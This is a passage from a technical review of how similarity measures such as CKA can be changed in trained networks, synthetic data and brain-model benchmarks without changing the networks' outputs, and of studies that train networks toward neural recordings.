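where $\gamma$ is the smaller of the two datasets' participation ratios. An angular Procrustes score of 0.9 guarantees a CKA above 0.9 if $\gamma$ is below about 3.9. For references with many equally strong components, the guarantee can fail. Suppose $X$ has 278 equal components, and $Y$ is a copy that shifts 4 percent of the total variance into one of them. The angular Procrustes score is 0.90, but the CKA is 0.83. Cloos and colleagues were right to limit their claim about CKA to the dataset they tested.

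### Does contravariance theory contradict this?

*Contravariance Theory* includes a proof that a nearly perfect linear CKA implies a good Procrustes match and a good regression fit. This seems to contradict the finding that high CKA permits low Procrustes scores. The proof concerns the limit as CKA approaches 1, however, and uses the same Powers–Størmer inequality as Harvey and colleagues. Restated as a share of the reference's variance, the result is

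$$1-\mathrm{NBS}^2\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2r\,(1-\mathrm{CKA})}{\gamma}}$$

The left side is the unmatched share of variance, and $\gamma$ is the participation ratio of the reference. $r$ is the rank of the difference between the two kernels after one is multiplied by the best overall scale factor. Rank counts every dimension in which they differ, however slightly, so it is never smaller than the participation ratio of that difference.

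For data the size of the Siegel recordings, $r$ can be as high as 461. With an illustrative $\gamma$ of 10, the bound at a CKA of 0.9 is about 3, which guarantees nothing because the unmatched share cannot exceed 1. To guarantee that Procrustes matches 90 percent of the variance, the CKA would have to be about 0.9999. The bound is therefore consistent with the wide range of Procrustes scores at a CKA of 0.9, and with an optimizer that stops just below 1 and leaves out the cue.

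The earlier example essentially reaches this bound. There, one dataset lacked 100 small components that together held a tenth of the variance, and the CKA was 0.9995. Setting $r$ to 100 in the formula gives an unmatched share of exactly one tenth, ignoring a tiny rescaling of the other components.

*Contravariance Theory* also gives a faster rate, at which the unmatched share shrinks in proportion to $1-\mathrm{CKA}$ instead of its square root. This rate holds only if the kernels keep a fixed rank and their nonzero eigenvalues stay above some minimum. Recordings with a long tail of weak components nearly violate the second condition.

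The proof about "ridge" similarity treats ridge regression as the best fit among all linear maps with an intercept, which makes it equivalent to plain regression on centered data. Its conclusion therefore does not cover the cross-validated score with a fixed penalty that moved independently in the joint optimization.

Both lines of work agree that a good regression fit does not imply a high CKA. *Contravariance Theory* constructs two networks that compute the same function from the same two features. One network has $M$ copies of one feature and a single copy of the other, and the second network has the reverse. A linear map converts either layer exactly into the other, yet their CKA is

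$$\frac{2M}{M^2+1}$$

which is 0.8 for two copies and 0.2 for ten.

The paper's main theorems instead concern whether networks that solve the same task must come to resemble each other. They start from weak alignment, in which a linear map with an offset converts one network's responses into the other's. If two networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, and the task makes real use of the nonlinearity in each unit between them, those units must also be strongly aligned, meaning that they match one to one, up to rescaling. A misaligned unit would introduce a nonlinearity into the next layer's responses that no linear map could reproduce. Another theorem extends the match backward from the final layer for networks without redundant units, except at rare parameter settings.

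On this basis, *Contravariance Theory* suggests that the search for the right metric is "a bit moot" for minimal networks that solve hard tasks. Raw CKA is an exception even for these networks, so the paper corrects for duplicated and rescaled features before proving that CKA must be high. The theorems do not apply to a synthetic dataset $Y$, which performs no task and has no next layer to constrain it. The paper leaves to future work the empirical question of whether brains and trained networks are close enough to minimal.

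## Changing CKA inside a network while its outputs stay the same

Direct optimization can set the entries of the synthetic dataset $Y$ to any values, because no later layers use them. A trained network's activations are more constrained, because later layers must turn them into correct answers. If this constraint largely determined the activations, CKA could hardly change without the outputs changing, and the counterexamples from synthetic data would matter less for networks that perform a task. Several groups have tested this by optimizing CKA inside trained networks.

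### A network joined to itself

Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues ran an early version of this test in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021). They used stitching, in which the first layers of one network feed the last layers of another through an added linear layer. They stitched an image classifier to itself and started the added layer as the identity, which passes activations on unchanged, so the stitched network began as an exact replica of the original.

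They then trained only the added layer, using a loss that penalized both classification errors and the CKA between the original and transformed activations. CKA fell below 0.7, while accuracy stayed essentially the same. For comparison, when they stitched together ResNets trained from different random starts, the average CKA at the joint was 0.92. By this measure, the altered network was less similar to the original than separately trained networks usually are to each other.

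As long as the added layer stays invertible, plain regression would still recover the original activations exactly. A low CKA in this experiment is therefore not evidence that information has been lost.

CKA also fell without a penalty in experiments by Csiszárik and colleagues. They stitched together pairs of separately trained 10-layer networks with an added layer, which started as the linear map that best fitted one network's activations to the other's. Training this layer on the task improved the stitched networks' performance and lowered the CKA at the joint.

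### Choosing a network's CKA map

Instead of training one added layer, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, retrained entire networks and controlled the CKA between every pair of layers. Researchers often display these values as a CKA map, a grid $M$ in which $M_{ij}$ is the CKA between layers $i$ and $j$ of the same network. Starting from a trained network with weights $\theta^*$, Davari and colleagues looked for new weights $\theta$ that minimize

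$$\mathcal L_{\text{distill}}(f_{\theta^*},f_\theta)+\lambda\sum_{i,j}\ln\cosh\big(M_{ij}(\theta)-M_{ij}^{\text{target}}\big)$$

The first term is a distillation loss, which penalizes differences between the new network's output probabilities and the original's. The second penalizes differences between the new network's CKA map and a target map using $\ln\cosh$, which is close to half the squared error for differences as small as those between two CKA values.

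The weight $\lambda$ starts at 500 and adapts during training. At each iteration, the program compares the current validation accuracy with the original network's. If accuracy has dropped by more than a set tolerance, the program multiplies $\lambda$ by 0.8, which gives the outputs more priority. Otherwise it divides $\lambda$ by 0.8, which gives the map more priority.

Davari and colleagues applied this to a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They computed CKA with the debiased estimator and retrained the network for 30 epochs (passes through the training data). They repeated the experiment with CKA based on a radial basis function (RBF) kernel.

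| Change to the CKA map | Test accuracy, linear CKA | Test accuracy, RBF CKA |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| Raise CKA between the first and last layers | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| Raise CKA between all layers | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| Lower CKA between all layers | 85.4% | 84.3% |

Driving linear CKA up or down lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point. Earlier studies had found little similarity between the early and late layers of well-trained networks, but this network classifies almost as well when CKA between its early and late layers is high.

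To show how freely the CKA map can be changed, Davari and colleagues also optimized it to match drawings of a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a bow and arrow, and a sword. The map covers eight layers and is symmetric with ones on the diagonal, so each picture has 28 adjustable values. The resulting maps closely resembled the drawings, and accuracy stayed between 85.3 and 85.7 percent. Allowing a larger drop in accuracy made the pictures sharper.

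Another target map came from research on network width. The CKA maps of very wide networks often contain a large block of layers that all look alike, and researchers had used such blocks to draw conclusions about what wide networks learn. Davari and colleagues took ResNet-34 networks with two, four and five times the usual width and trained them to match the map of a network of normal width. The blocks disappeared, and the wide networks' maps became nearly identical to the target. Accuracy changed from 93.9 to 93.3 percent at twice the usual width, from 93.7 to 94.1 percent at four times, and from 93.7 to 93.2 percent at five times.

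These results show that accuracy hardly constrains the CKA map. They are weaker evidence that the outputs hardly constrain it, because two networks with 85 percent accuracy can misclassify different images. Davari and colleagues used a distillation temperature of 0.2, which in the usual convention sharpens the output probabilities, so the loss mostly preserves the top class rather than the exact outputs. They also did not report how many individual predictions changed.

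### Displacing one class of images

To find out how the optimizer had changed the map, Davari and colleagues plotted the last hidden layer of the network in which it had raised CKA between all layers. Many of the images from one class had moved far away from everything else in roughly the same direction, although the objective did not require this.

They had already proved a theorem about such displacements. Let $X$ be a centered activation matrix with one row per image. Leave a fraction $\rho$ of the images, the set $S$, where they are, and move all the others by a distance $c$ in a single direction. As $c$ grows, the CKA between the original and the changed activations approaches

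$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\|\mu_S\|^2}{\mathbb E\|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{\gamma}$$

where $\mu_S$ is the average activation of the images in $S$, $\mathbb E\|x\|^2$ is the mean squared length of all the activations, and $\gamma$ is the participation ratio of $X$.

A short derivation shows where the factors come from. After a large displacement, almost all the variance in the changed table $Y$ reflects which images moved. Let $q$ be the column that marks the moved images with 1 and the others with 0, after centering. Then $YY^\top$ is nearly proportional to $qq^\top$, and with $K=XX^\top$ the CKA becomes

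$$\frac{q^\top K q}{\|q\|^2\,\|K\|_F}$$

Since $X$ is centered, the moved rows sum to the negative of the unmoved rows' sum, so $q^\top Kq=n^2\rho^2\|\mu_S\|^2$ for $n$ images. Substituting $\|q\|^2=n\rho(1-\rho)$ and $\|K\|_F=n\,\mathbb E\|x\|^2/\sqrt\gamma$ gives the limit. The product of its first two factors is the share of $X$'s variance that was between the moved and unmoved rows before the move.

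Suppose $S$ contains 10 percent of the images, the ratio $\|\mu_S\|^2/\mathbb E\|x\|^2$ is 0.3, and the participation ratio is 10. The limit is then

$$\frac{0.1}{0.9}\times0.3\times\sqrt{10}\approx0.11$$

Moving 10 percent of the images has the same effect on CKA as moving the other 90 percent, because centering removes any shift common to all images. Moving a tenth of the images, such as one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, can therefore reduce CKA from 1 to about 0.11.

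The displacement need not be enormous. If it is at right angles to all the existing variation, the same example gives the following values. Distance is in units of the root-mean-square length of the centered activations.

| Distance moved | CKA with the original activations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.14 |
| No limit | 0.11 |

The network's outputs can stay the same after this displacement because the next layer computes weighted sums of the activations. If its weights are orthogonal to the displacement, the displacement adds nothing to those sums. A linear classifier can also keep the same boundary and margins if the points move parallel to the boundary or away from it.

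Davari and colleagues checked this on the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network, using 10,000 training images. They moved the activations of one class in a direction that crossed none of a linear classifier's boundaries. CKA quickly dropped toward zero, but the classifier still labeled more than 90 percent of the images correctly.

Moving a single image's activations also lowered CKA, but only at much greater distances. One image among 10,000 has to move about 100 typical lengths before its displacement accounts for as much variance as all the original activations together. Anyone who plotted the data would notice such an outlier, whereas a displaced class could pass for a feature the network had learned.

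The theorem covers lowering CKA, but the same mechanism explains why a displaced class appeared in a network trained to raise it. If two layers displace the same images far enough, both stimulus-by-stimulus matrices become nearly proportional to $qq^\top$, and the CKA between the layers approaches 1 regardless of what else they represent. Davari and colleagues plotted only the last hidden layer, so the other layers may have reached a high CKA in another way.

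CKA weights components by their variance. This is why it could be near 1 in the Siegel recordings even though much of the cue was missing, and why it can be near 0 in these networks even though nothing the network uses has changed.

### Walking through weights that preserve the outputs

A loss that combines the task with a CKA target lets the optimizer trade one for the other. The method in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (HNC) instead restricts the changes to directions in weight space that barely affect the outputs. It begins with a trained network, the anchor, whose weights are $\theta_0$, and measures how far the outputs have drifted from the anchor's on a fixed set of inputs:

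$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_x\|f_\theta(x)-f_{\theta_0}(x)\|^2$$

This loss and its gradient are both zero at the anchor, so for a small change $\delta$ in the weights, the loss is about $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The outputs change quickly along directions where $H$ has large eigenvalues and hardly change along directions where its eigenvalues are near zero. Trained networks usually have many of these flat directions. In a small recurrent network with 4,611 weights, 37 percent of the directions had eigenvalues below one ten-millionth of the largest.

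To change CKA, the method takes the gradient of the desired change, $\nabla\varphi$, and suppresses the part that would alter the outputs:

$$d=(I+H/\mu)^{-1}\,\nabla\varphi$$

This multiplies the gradient's component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ by $1/(1+\lambda_i/\mu)$, which nearly removes components along steep directions and leaves those along flat directions almost unchanged. After a small step along $d$, the program takes a few ordinary gradient steps on $\mathcal L$ to correct any drift in the outputs. If the drift is still too large, it undoes the step and tries a shorter one. Because the curvature changes as the weights change, it recalculates $d$ at the new weights.

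Storing the Hessian $H$ of a vision transformer with 22 million weights would take about 1.9 petabytes. The method avoids this because it uses only products of $H$ with individual vectors, each of which takes about as much computation as one gradient. One step for this network took about a minute on a single GPU.

#### A small memory network

The researchers first applied the method to 64-unit recurrent networks trained to store the most recent pulse on each of three inputs. The trained networks stored the eight possible memories as eight fixed points, states that persist when the input stops. Walks that lowered CKA with the anchor changed the number of fixed points and left the networks with lower CKA with the anchor than independently trained networks had. Accuracy stayed above 99.9 percent. Another 8,000 steps of ordinary training did not bring the networks back toward the anchor.

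However, a network from a CKA-steered walk recovered less well than the anchor when the researchers disturbed its internal state. Two networks can give the same outputs on normal inputs and still differ in robustness, so a low CKA between them may sometimes reflect a real difference that accuracy does not measure.

The researchers also compared HNC with training on the task while penalizing CKA. Over 600 steps, HNC reached a lower CKA at every level of task loss. The penalized networks exceeded the loss limit within the first 20 steps, and nearly all of the change in their CKA happened while they performed poorly, before they returned to a low loss. Reporting only the final accuracy, as Davari and colleagues did, does not show whether a network kept performing well while its CKA changed.

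#### A vision transformer

The larger test used ViT-S, a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet images. The method kept the network's outputs fixed on 512 photographs of places while lowering the highest CKA between any layer of the new network and any layer of the anchor. Because the penalty covers every pair of layers, it still applies if a layer becomes similar to a different layer of the anchor.

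The weights changed by only 1.3 percent in norm, but the resulting network had a lower CKA with the anchor than did any of seven other trained vision models, or even an untrained transformer. CKA also fell on photographs not used in the walk. The network's top predictions on the 512 photographs matched the anchor's, and its ImageNet accuracy dropped by less than 1 percent.

Damage to the network could also lower CKA, so the researchers added random noise to the anchor's weights as a control. Noise that reduced accuracy by the same amount left CKA above 0.98. Even noise that reduced accuracy to chance left CKA much higher than HNC did.

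Another control shows why it matters which property of the outputs an experiment preserves. The researchers constrained walks on 512 labeled ImageNet images to preserve either the network's full outputs, its loss on each image, or only its average loss. They counted how often the network's top prediction on those images still matched the anchor's.

| Held fixed | Number of constraints | Match at CKA 0.8 | Match at CKA 0.6 | Match at CKA 0.4 |
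|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full outputs | 512,000 | 99.6% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Loss on each image | 512 | 91.6% | 89.4% | 87.5% |
| Average loss | 1 | 83.1% | 81.1% | 79.3% |

By the time CKA reaches 0.4, a network can change a fifth of its predictions if only its average loss is held fixed, but it changes fewer than one in a hundred if its full outputs are held fixed. CKA can therefore be changed even under a strict definition of "the same outputs".

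The new networks' outputs still match the anchor's only approximately on other images. The researchers compared the new networks with copies of the anchor whose last stage of training was repeated with a different random seed. On ImageNet and three harder variants of it, the new networks agreed with the anchor about as often as these copies did, and generally somewhat more often.

The walk can also raise CKA. In one experiment, the researchers steered ViT-S toward a larger transformer, ViT-B, whose weights stayed fixed. The average CKA between corresponding layers rose from 0.78 to 0.96, while ViT-S kept 96 percent of its predictions on the 256 images used to constrain it. On 5,000 other images, it kept about 90 percent of its predictions and lost slightly more than one percentage point of accuracy. The task therefore did not limit the two networks' CKA to the original 0.78. The same procedure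 can also change how well a network's features predict brain recordings.

The theorems in *Contravariance Theory* do not rule out these findings, because the theorems concern networks without redundant units. The recurrent network had many redundant units. When the researchers steered a walk toward removing units, they could delete 53 of its 64 units and keep perfect accuracy.

It is also unclear how much information about the images the vision transformer gained or lost. The overlap between the two networks' nearest neighbors fell along with CKA, but both measures change even when a network only stretches some directions and shrinks others. Using regression to predict the anchor's activations from the new network's on held-out images would help distinguish lost information from information stored at a different scale.

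### CKA as a training objective

If CKA can change without affecting the outputs, lowering it may be a poor way to make networks behave differently. Yunis's doctoral thesis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), tested this with ensembles, which are groups of networks used together that benefit if their members learn different features. Yunis trained the members one after another and added a penalty to each new member's task loss. The penalty was the new member's average CKA, over selected layers, with a randomly chosen earlier member. The outputs were free to change, unlike in the previous experiments.

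The penalty improved accuracy on images. Yunis trained ensembles of ResNet-18 networks on a low-resolution version of ImageNet, then fitted a linear classifier to their combined activations to sort images from a different dataset, CIFAR-100, into 100 classes. Accuracy was 0.298 for an ordinary ensemble, 0.357 for one trained with the CKA penalty, and 0.251 for a single network four times as wide. The penalized ensemble's score is the best from several penalty settings, which favors it somewhat, but the gain is much larger than the reported uncertainties of 0.003 and 0.004.

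The penalty made almost no difference for language models. Yunis trained six small transformers on simple stories and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia. The cross-entropy, which is lower for better predictions, was 7.68 for the ordinary ensemble and 7.69 with the penalty. Four variants of the penalty gave cross-entropies between 7.69 and 7.72.

To see why, Yunis calculated the CKA between different members' gradients of the task loss. The penalty lowered the CKA between activations in both the image networks and the language models. It also lowered the CKA between gradients in the image networks, but the language models' gradients stayed as similar as in an ordinary ensemble. The language models' activations had become less similar without the models learning to predict text differently.

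Yunis suspects that image classification leaves a network enough spare capacity to solve the task in another way, while language modeling does not, so in language models the optimizer finds a superficial change instead. The original penalty made this easy because it compared 64 text sequences at a time, each represented by 196,608 numbers, so a network might have lowered CKA just by moving information from one word position to another. Two of the variants prevented this by averaging over positions or comparing individual positions, but they did not help either.

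A displacement that does not affect later layers would also fit the evidence, since it changes neither the outputs nor the error signal that flows back from them, but Yunis did not look for one. Comparing gradients is still a useful check because it can show that an optimizer has changed the activations without changing what the network learns from its errors.

The strongest evidence that CKA can matter for a network's performance comes from raising it before training. In *Transferring Architecture as an Optimization Prior*, Subramaniam, Katz and Cheung (2026) trained a network to have high CKA with a deeper "guide" network that had random weights and no training, then discarded the guide and trained the network normally. With a 152-layer guide, the ImageNet accuracy of an 18-layer ResNet rose from 68.16 to 71.71 percent. A guide with the same depth as the network raised it only to 69.00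 percent, and a shallower 10-layer guide lowered it to 67.54 percent. Aligning the networks on random noise instead of real images also improved later performance. Part of the explanation is that the matrix $XX^\top$, from which CKA is computed, also affects how the network starts to learn. If the final layer's weights start at zero, the first training step changes the outputs by $-\eta XX^\top G$, where $X$ holds the uncentered activations, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs. An error on one image therefore affects the outputs for other images in proportion to how similar their activations are. This is consistent with the experiments with fixed outputs, because an untrained network has no learned function to preserve, and many different similarity matrices can produce the same outputs. The method also has little effect when CKA is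 already high. Two untrained transformers that divided images into patches of different sizes started with a CKA of about 0.95, and raising it further helped little, whereas matching each image's nearest neighbors improved accuracy substantially.

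## Raising a network's match to brain recordings

A network's CKA with another network can change a great deal while its outputs stay nearly the same. Neuroscientists rank models by how well they match a brain, and that match may be just as easy to change. Researchers have therefore optimized working networks to match neural recordings. In one experiment they held the network's outputs fixed, and in others they trained the network on its task at the same time and checked whether it performed better.

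### Steering a Brain-Score with the outputs fixed

In the fixed-output experiment, *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* raised or lowered a network's score on Brain-Score's test for macaque inferior temporal cortex (IT) by changing weights only along directions that barely affect the outputs.

The official test predicts each recording site's responses by partial least squares, a regression that first condenses the network's features into a few combinations (here 25) that covary strongly with the recordings. An iterative procedure finds these combinations, and the researchers chose not to differentiate through it. They steered by a simpler stand-in instead. They projected the features onto 64 principal components of the original network's features and kept those directions fixed. They then split the steering images in half, fitted a ridge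 regression on one half and correlated its predictions with the recordings on the other:

$$\varphi=\frac1s\sum_{j=1}^{s}\mathrm{corr}\big(Z_{\text{test}}\,w_j,\;x_{j,\text{test}}\big),\qquad w_j=(Z_{\text{fit}}^\top Z_{\text{fit}}+\lambda I)^{-1}Z_{\text{fit}}^\top x_{j,\text{fit}}$$

Here $Z$ contains the projected features, $x_j$ contains the responses at site $j$, and $s$ is the number of sites. Every step of the calculation is differentiable, so the walk can follow the gradient of $\varphi$ up or down.

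Reporting the official score instead of $\varphi$ is a useful safeguard because a network can weaken the fixed ridge penalty in $\varphi$ just by enlarging its features. The official score uses partial least squares, whose predictions don't change when all the features are multiplied by the same factor, so raising it requires changing the pattern of the features.

The researchers steered two vision transformers, the 86-million-weight model at the top of Brain-Score's neural leaderboard and the 22-million-weight ViT-S, which had the lowest score of the seven models they compared.

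| Network | Evaluated on | Steered down | Steered up | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard model | Images and sites used for steering | 0.618 | 0.719 | 0.101 |
| Leaderboard model | Images and sites not used for steering | – | – | 0.039 |
| ViT-S | Held-out images | 0.546 | 0.627 | 0.081 |
| Seven architectures, unsteered | Same scoring procedure | – | – | 0.074 |

Both networks kept their top prediction on at least 94 percent of images. The scores are correlations divided by the noise ceiling of 0.82, so the leaderboard model's median correlation with a recording site ranged from about 0.51 to 0.59. The scores for three earlier visual areas, V1, V2 and V4, hardly changed, so the walk didn't simply make the features better or worse at predicting neurons in general.

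The researchers conclude that steering one network can change its score as much as switching architectures does. This holds for ViT-S on held-out images, but for the leaderboard model it holds only on the images and sites used for steering. On new ones, the leaderboard model's difference is about half the spread across architectures. Each difference compares a network steered to lower its score with one steered to raise it, so it overstates how much steering could improve the original network's score.

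Scores vary little across architectures. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) scored markedly different networks on the same IT recordings and on recordings from earlier visual areas. After training, the standard deviation of the scores was below 0.03. With differences this small, a change that barely affects a network's predictions can reorder a leaderboard.

### Regression fit as a proxy

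Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain*, object to ranking brain models by regression fit. In their view, neuroscientists never settled what makes a model of the brain good, adopted regression fit as a proxy, and then overfitted to it. They describe a case in which the most predictive models disagreed with key properties of the neural circuit. They see this as an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good once people optimize for it. Searching for the best linear fit, they argue, mostly reveals which kinds of features linear regression favors.

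Their paper is an opinion piece. "Overfitting" here can mean fitting the particular images and neurons in a dataset, or fitting the score instead of what it is meant to measure. The leaderboard model shows some of the first kind, because more than half of the difference in its score disappears on new images and recording sites. Held-out data cannot detect the second kind. The remaining 0.039 may reflect features that are closer to those of IT, or features that are easier to use in a linear regression.

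In a controlled experiment using these same recordings, Malhotra and Bowers (2024) found that a good proportion of the networks' scores came from the backgrounds of the images rather than the objects. A network could therefore raise its IT score by representing backgrounds better, although the benchmark is supposed to be about object recognition.

A harder test is to use a network to control neurons. Researchers generate images that the network predicts will raise or lower a neuron's activity, then show them to the animal. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) report in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* that networks that predict neural activity well do not always control it well. Running this test on the two steered versions of one network would show whether the version with the higher score has learned more about IT.

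### Training for agreement between people

A study of electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp, tried to raise CKA between people. Notaro, Rossato and Puthusserypady (2026), in *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning*, trained a network to tell which of five movements a person was imagining. The recordings were the network's input here, not its target. The extra loss compared the features that the network computed for different people:

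$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{classification}}+\lambda\,(1-\mathrm{CKA})$$

The experiment used $\lambda$ values of 0, 1, 10 and 30, with three random seeds. Training was repeated for every setting, once for each of the nineteen volunteers, with that volunteer left out.

Agreement between people was measured without CKA, using a dissimilarity matrix for each person that contains the distances between the five imagined movements, computed from the held-out features. Agreement is the average rank correlation between pairs of people's matrices. The reliability ceiling is the average correlation between each person's matrix and the mean matrix of everyone else. If training made people's representations more alike, agreement should rise toward the ceiling.

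| CKA weight $\lambda$ | Highest CKA in training | Held-out agreement | Reliability ceiling | Gap | Accuracy (chance 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.153 | 0.326 | 0.173 | 0.248 |
| 1 | 0.541 | 0.170 | 0.347 | 0.177 | 0.239 |
| 10 | 0.545 | 0.118 | 0.256 | 0.138 | 0.234 |
| 30 | 0.544 | 0.135 | 0.252 | 0.116 | 0.236 |

Agreement fell by 0.018, but its gap to the ceiling narrowed by a third because the ceiling fell by 0.074. Dividing agreement by the ceiling would also misleadingly suggest progress, since that ratio rose from 0.47 to 0.54 over the same runs. Across the twelve runs, the gap had a correlation of 0.89 with the ceiling.

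A simple model, not part of the study, shows why a small gap is ambiguous. Suppose each of $N$ people's matrices combines a pattern common to everyone with an independent private part, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between two people. Averaging over the other $N-1$ people shrinks the private parts, so the ceiling is

$$\kappa=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\rho+(1-\rho)/(N-1)}}$$

The gap $\kappa-\rho$ is zero both when everyone agrees perfectly and when there is no agreement at all. For nineteen people with an agreement of 0.153, the gap is about 0.19. If agreement fell to 0.05, the gap would shrink to 0.11.

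Brain-Score's ceiling doesn't have this problem, because it comes from the recordings alone and changing the network can't lower it. Some ceiling is still necessary because, as *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) points out, a raw score confounds model quality with data reliability.

A gap can also close because measured agreement rises too far. Notaro and colleagues simulated twelve people whose true agreement was 0.30, then applied a flexible transformation that gave everyone's features the same covariance. Measured agreement rose from 0.46 to 0.84 and the gap fell from 0.165 to 0.061, because the transformation made the representations more alike without uncovering anything they had in common.

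The EEG results do not show that training on CKA reduces agreement, because the changes are within the spread between seeds and do not rise or fall steadily with the weight. Five movements give only ten distances per person, which makes each matrix noisy. The network was also barely better than chance at the task, so there may have been little common structure to find. Increasing the weight thirtyfold left CKA near 0.545, so too small a weight was not what kept the score from rising.

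### Early evidence that neural targets help

Other researchers had already reported benefits from training with neural data. In 2019, Li, Brendel and colleagues, in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, showed mice 5,100 grayscale photographs while recording about 8,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex. They computed how similarly the neurons responded to each pair of images, $S^{\text{neural}}_{ij}$, and trained an image classifier to have the same similarities, $S^{\text{net}}_{ij}$. For each pair they added the following penalty to the classification loss:

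$$\big[\operatorname{arctanh}(S^{\text{net}}_{ij})-\operatorname{arctanh}(S^{\text{neural}}_{ij})\big]^2$$

When the similarities are not too close to 1 or −1, this is close to optimizing CKA. At the highest level of random noise in the test images, the classifier trained with neural data was correct about 50 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent for one trained without it. Training with neural data slightly reduced accuracy on clean images.

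It was also more resistant to adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an image chosen to make a network misclassify it. But adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered this way, worked far better. The median change needed to cause a misclassification, measured by the largest change to any pixel, was 0.0034 with the mouse data and 0.029 with adversarial training.

Dapello and colleagues later fine-tuned networks on recordings from monkey IT while also training them to recognize objects. According to MIT News' *When computer vision works more like a brain*, the trained network's IT layer also matched recordings from another monkey better, even for new images. The network therefore probably had not just memorized the first animals' responses. It also tended to succeed and fail on the same images as people, and it resisted adversarial attacks better than a network trained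 without neural data, although stronger attacks still succeeded.

### Shuffled targets and other controls

Training a network to satisfy an additional constraint can improve it whatever the constraint is. The usual control for this is to shuffle the neural responses across images, which destroys the information about how the brain responds to each image.

Li and colleagues included a shuffled target. They also used a non-brain target, the similarities from a layer of the image classifier VGG.

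| Target of the similarity loss | Median attack size, largest pixel change | Median attack size, Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| Layer of VGG | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Mouse responses, shuffled | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
| Mouse responses | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

The shuffled target produced at least half of the gain by either measure, so much of the protection against attacks did not depend on how mice see particular images, though the rest apparently did.

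Some of the remaining benefit may come from a greater reliance on low spatial frequencies, the coarse patterns of light and dark in an image. In *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) found this reliance in networks trained on mouse data. When shown images that combined the coarse content of one image with the fine detail of another, these networks were more likely than ordinary ones to classify them by the coarse content. Blurring images before classification also protected networks against attacks and noise, without any neural data.

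Later work with human brain scans had more success with controls. *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes an image classifier with a second output trained to reproduce the brain's response to each image. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) analyzed networks trained this way on seven areas of the human visual system. Training on later areas gave more protection against adversarial attacks than training on early ones, and networks trained on random or shuffled targets did not show these gains.

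Shao and colleagues then tested whether spatial frequency explained the gain in robustness. Across their networks, robustness rose with reliance on a middle band of frequencies that people need for recognizing objects (a rank correlation of 0.98). But training networks directly to rely on that band lowered their robustness. Training them to rely on low frequencies helped a little, even though it changed their frequency preferences much more than training on brain data had. Low frequencies may account for part of the benefit, but Shao and colleagues think most of it comes from how the networks arrange categories relative to each other.

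### Motor cortex as a teacher

Kapitonova and Ball (2026) ran the widest set of controls in *Distilling Neural Population Geometry into Transformers and GRUs for Motor Control*, a study of movement. They trained networks to reach for targets with a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles, and subtracted a weighted canonical correlation score from the reaching loss. The score measures how well a network's internal states correlate with recordings from a monkey's motor cortex after linear maps on both sides, so subtracting it rewards a closer match. They used recordings from three monkeys, two network architectures, 40 weights for the score and 100 random seeds per weight.

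On the targets used in training, the neural term cut the median squared error by 13 to 73 percent compared with training on the task alone. The reductions were similar for eight directions that appeared in neither the networks' training nor the neural data. Shuffling the recordings across reaches removed the benefit, so an arbitrary extra constraint was not enough to produce it. On the training targets, networks trained with shuffled recordings did better than task-only networks in three of six comparisons and worse in the other three.

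Kapitonova and Ball also used smooth Gaussian signals with the same distribution of variance as the recordings. When Cloos and colleagues optimized synthetic data, they could replace recordings with such noise and get nearly the same curves. For the arm controllers, however, the real recordings gave significantly lower errors overall than the noise did. So although a target's variances may determine how a score rises during optimization, the usefulness of raising it depends on more than those variances.

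The strongest control used the recorded position and velocity of the monkeys' hands as its target instead of neural data. Networks trained on the neural recordings had the lowest median error in all six comparisons for the second monkey, but networks trained on the hand movements had the lowest in eight of the twelve comparisons for the other two. Pooled over all the monkeys and both architectures, networks trained on the neural recordings did significantly better on the training targets and on the new directions, but not on a third set of targets that the networks had never practiced.

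The two targets are also more alike than they seem, because Kapitonova and Ball reduced the recordings before training to the part that best predicts hand position and velocity. Much of the benefit could therefore come from giving the network's internal states good information about the movement, which motor cortex happens to contain.

In motor cortex, similar patterns of activity tend to change in similar directions, a property neuroscientists call low tangling. Recurrent networks trained on the recordings also had low tangling, although the loss did not directly target it. This suggests that they picked up a more specific property of the brain activity.

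### Why some targets helped and others did not

The experiments that reported benefits all trained the network on a task as well as the neural target. Training on the task discourages changes that raise the similarity score but damage performance. The task loss alone does not explain the benefits, because the EEG network had one too. The steered vision transformers could not have shown a benefit on the images used to constrain them, because the method was designed to keep their outputs on those images the same.

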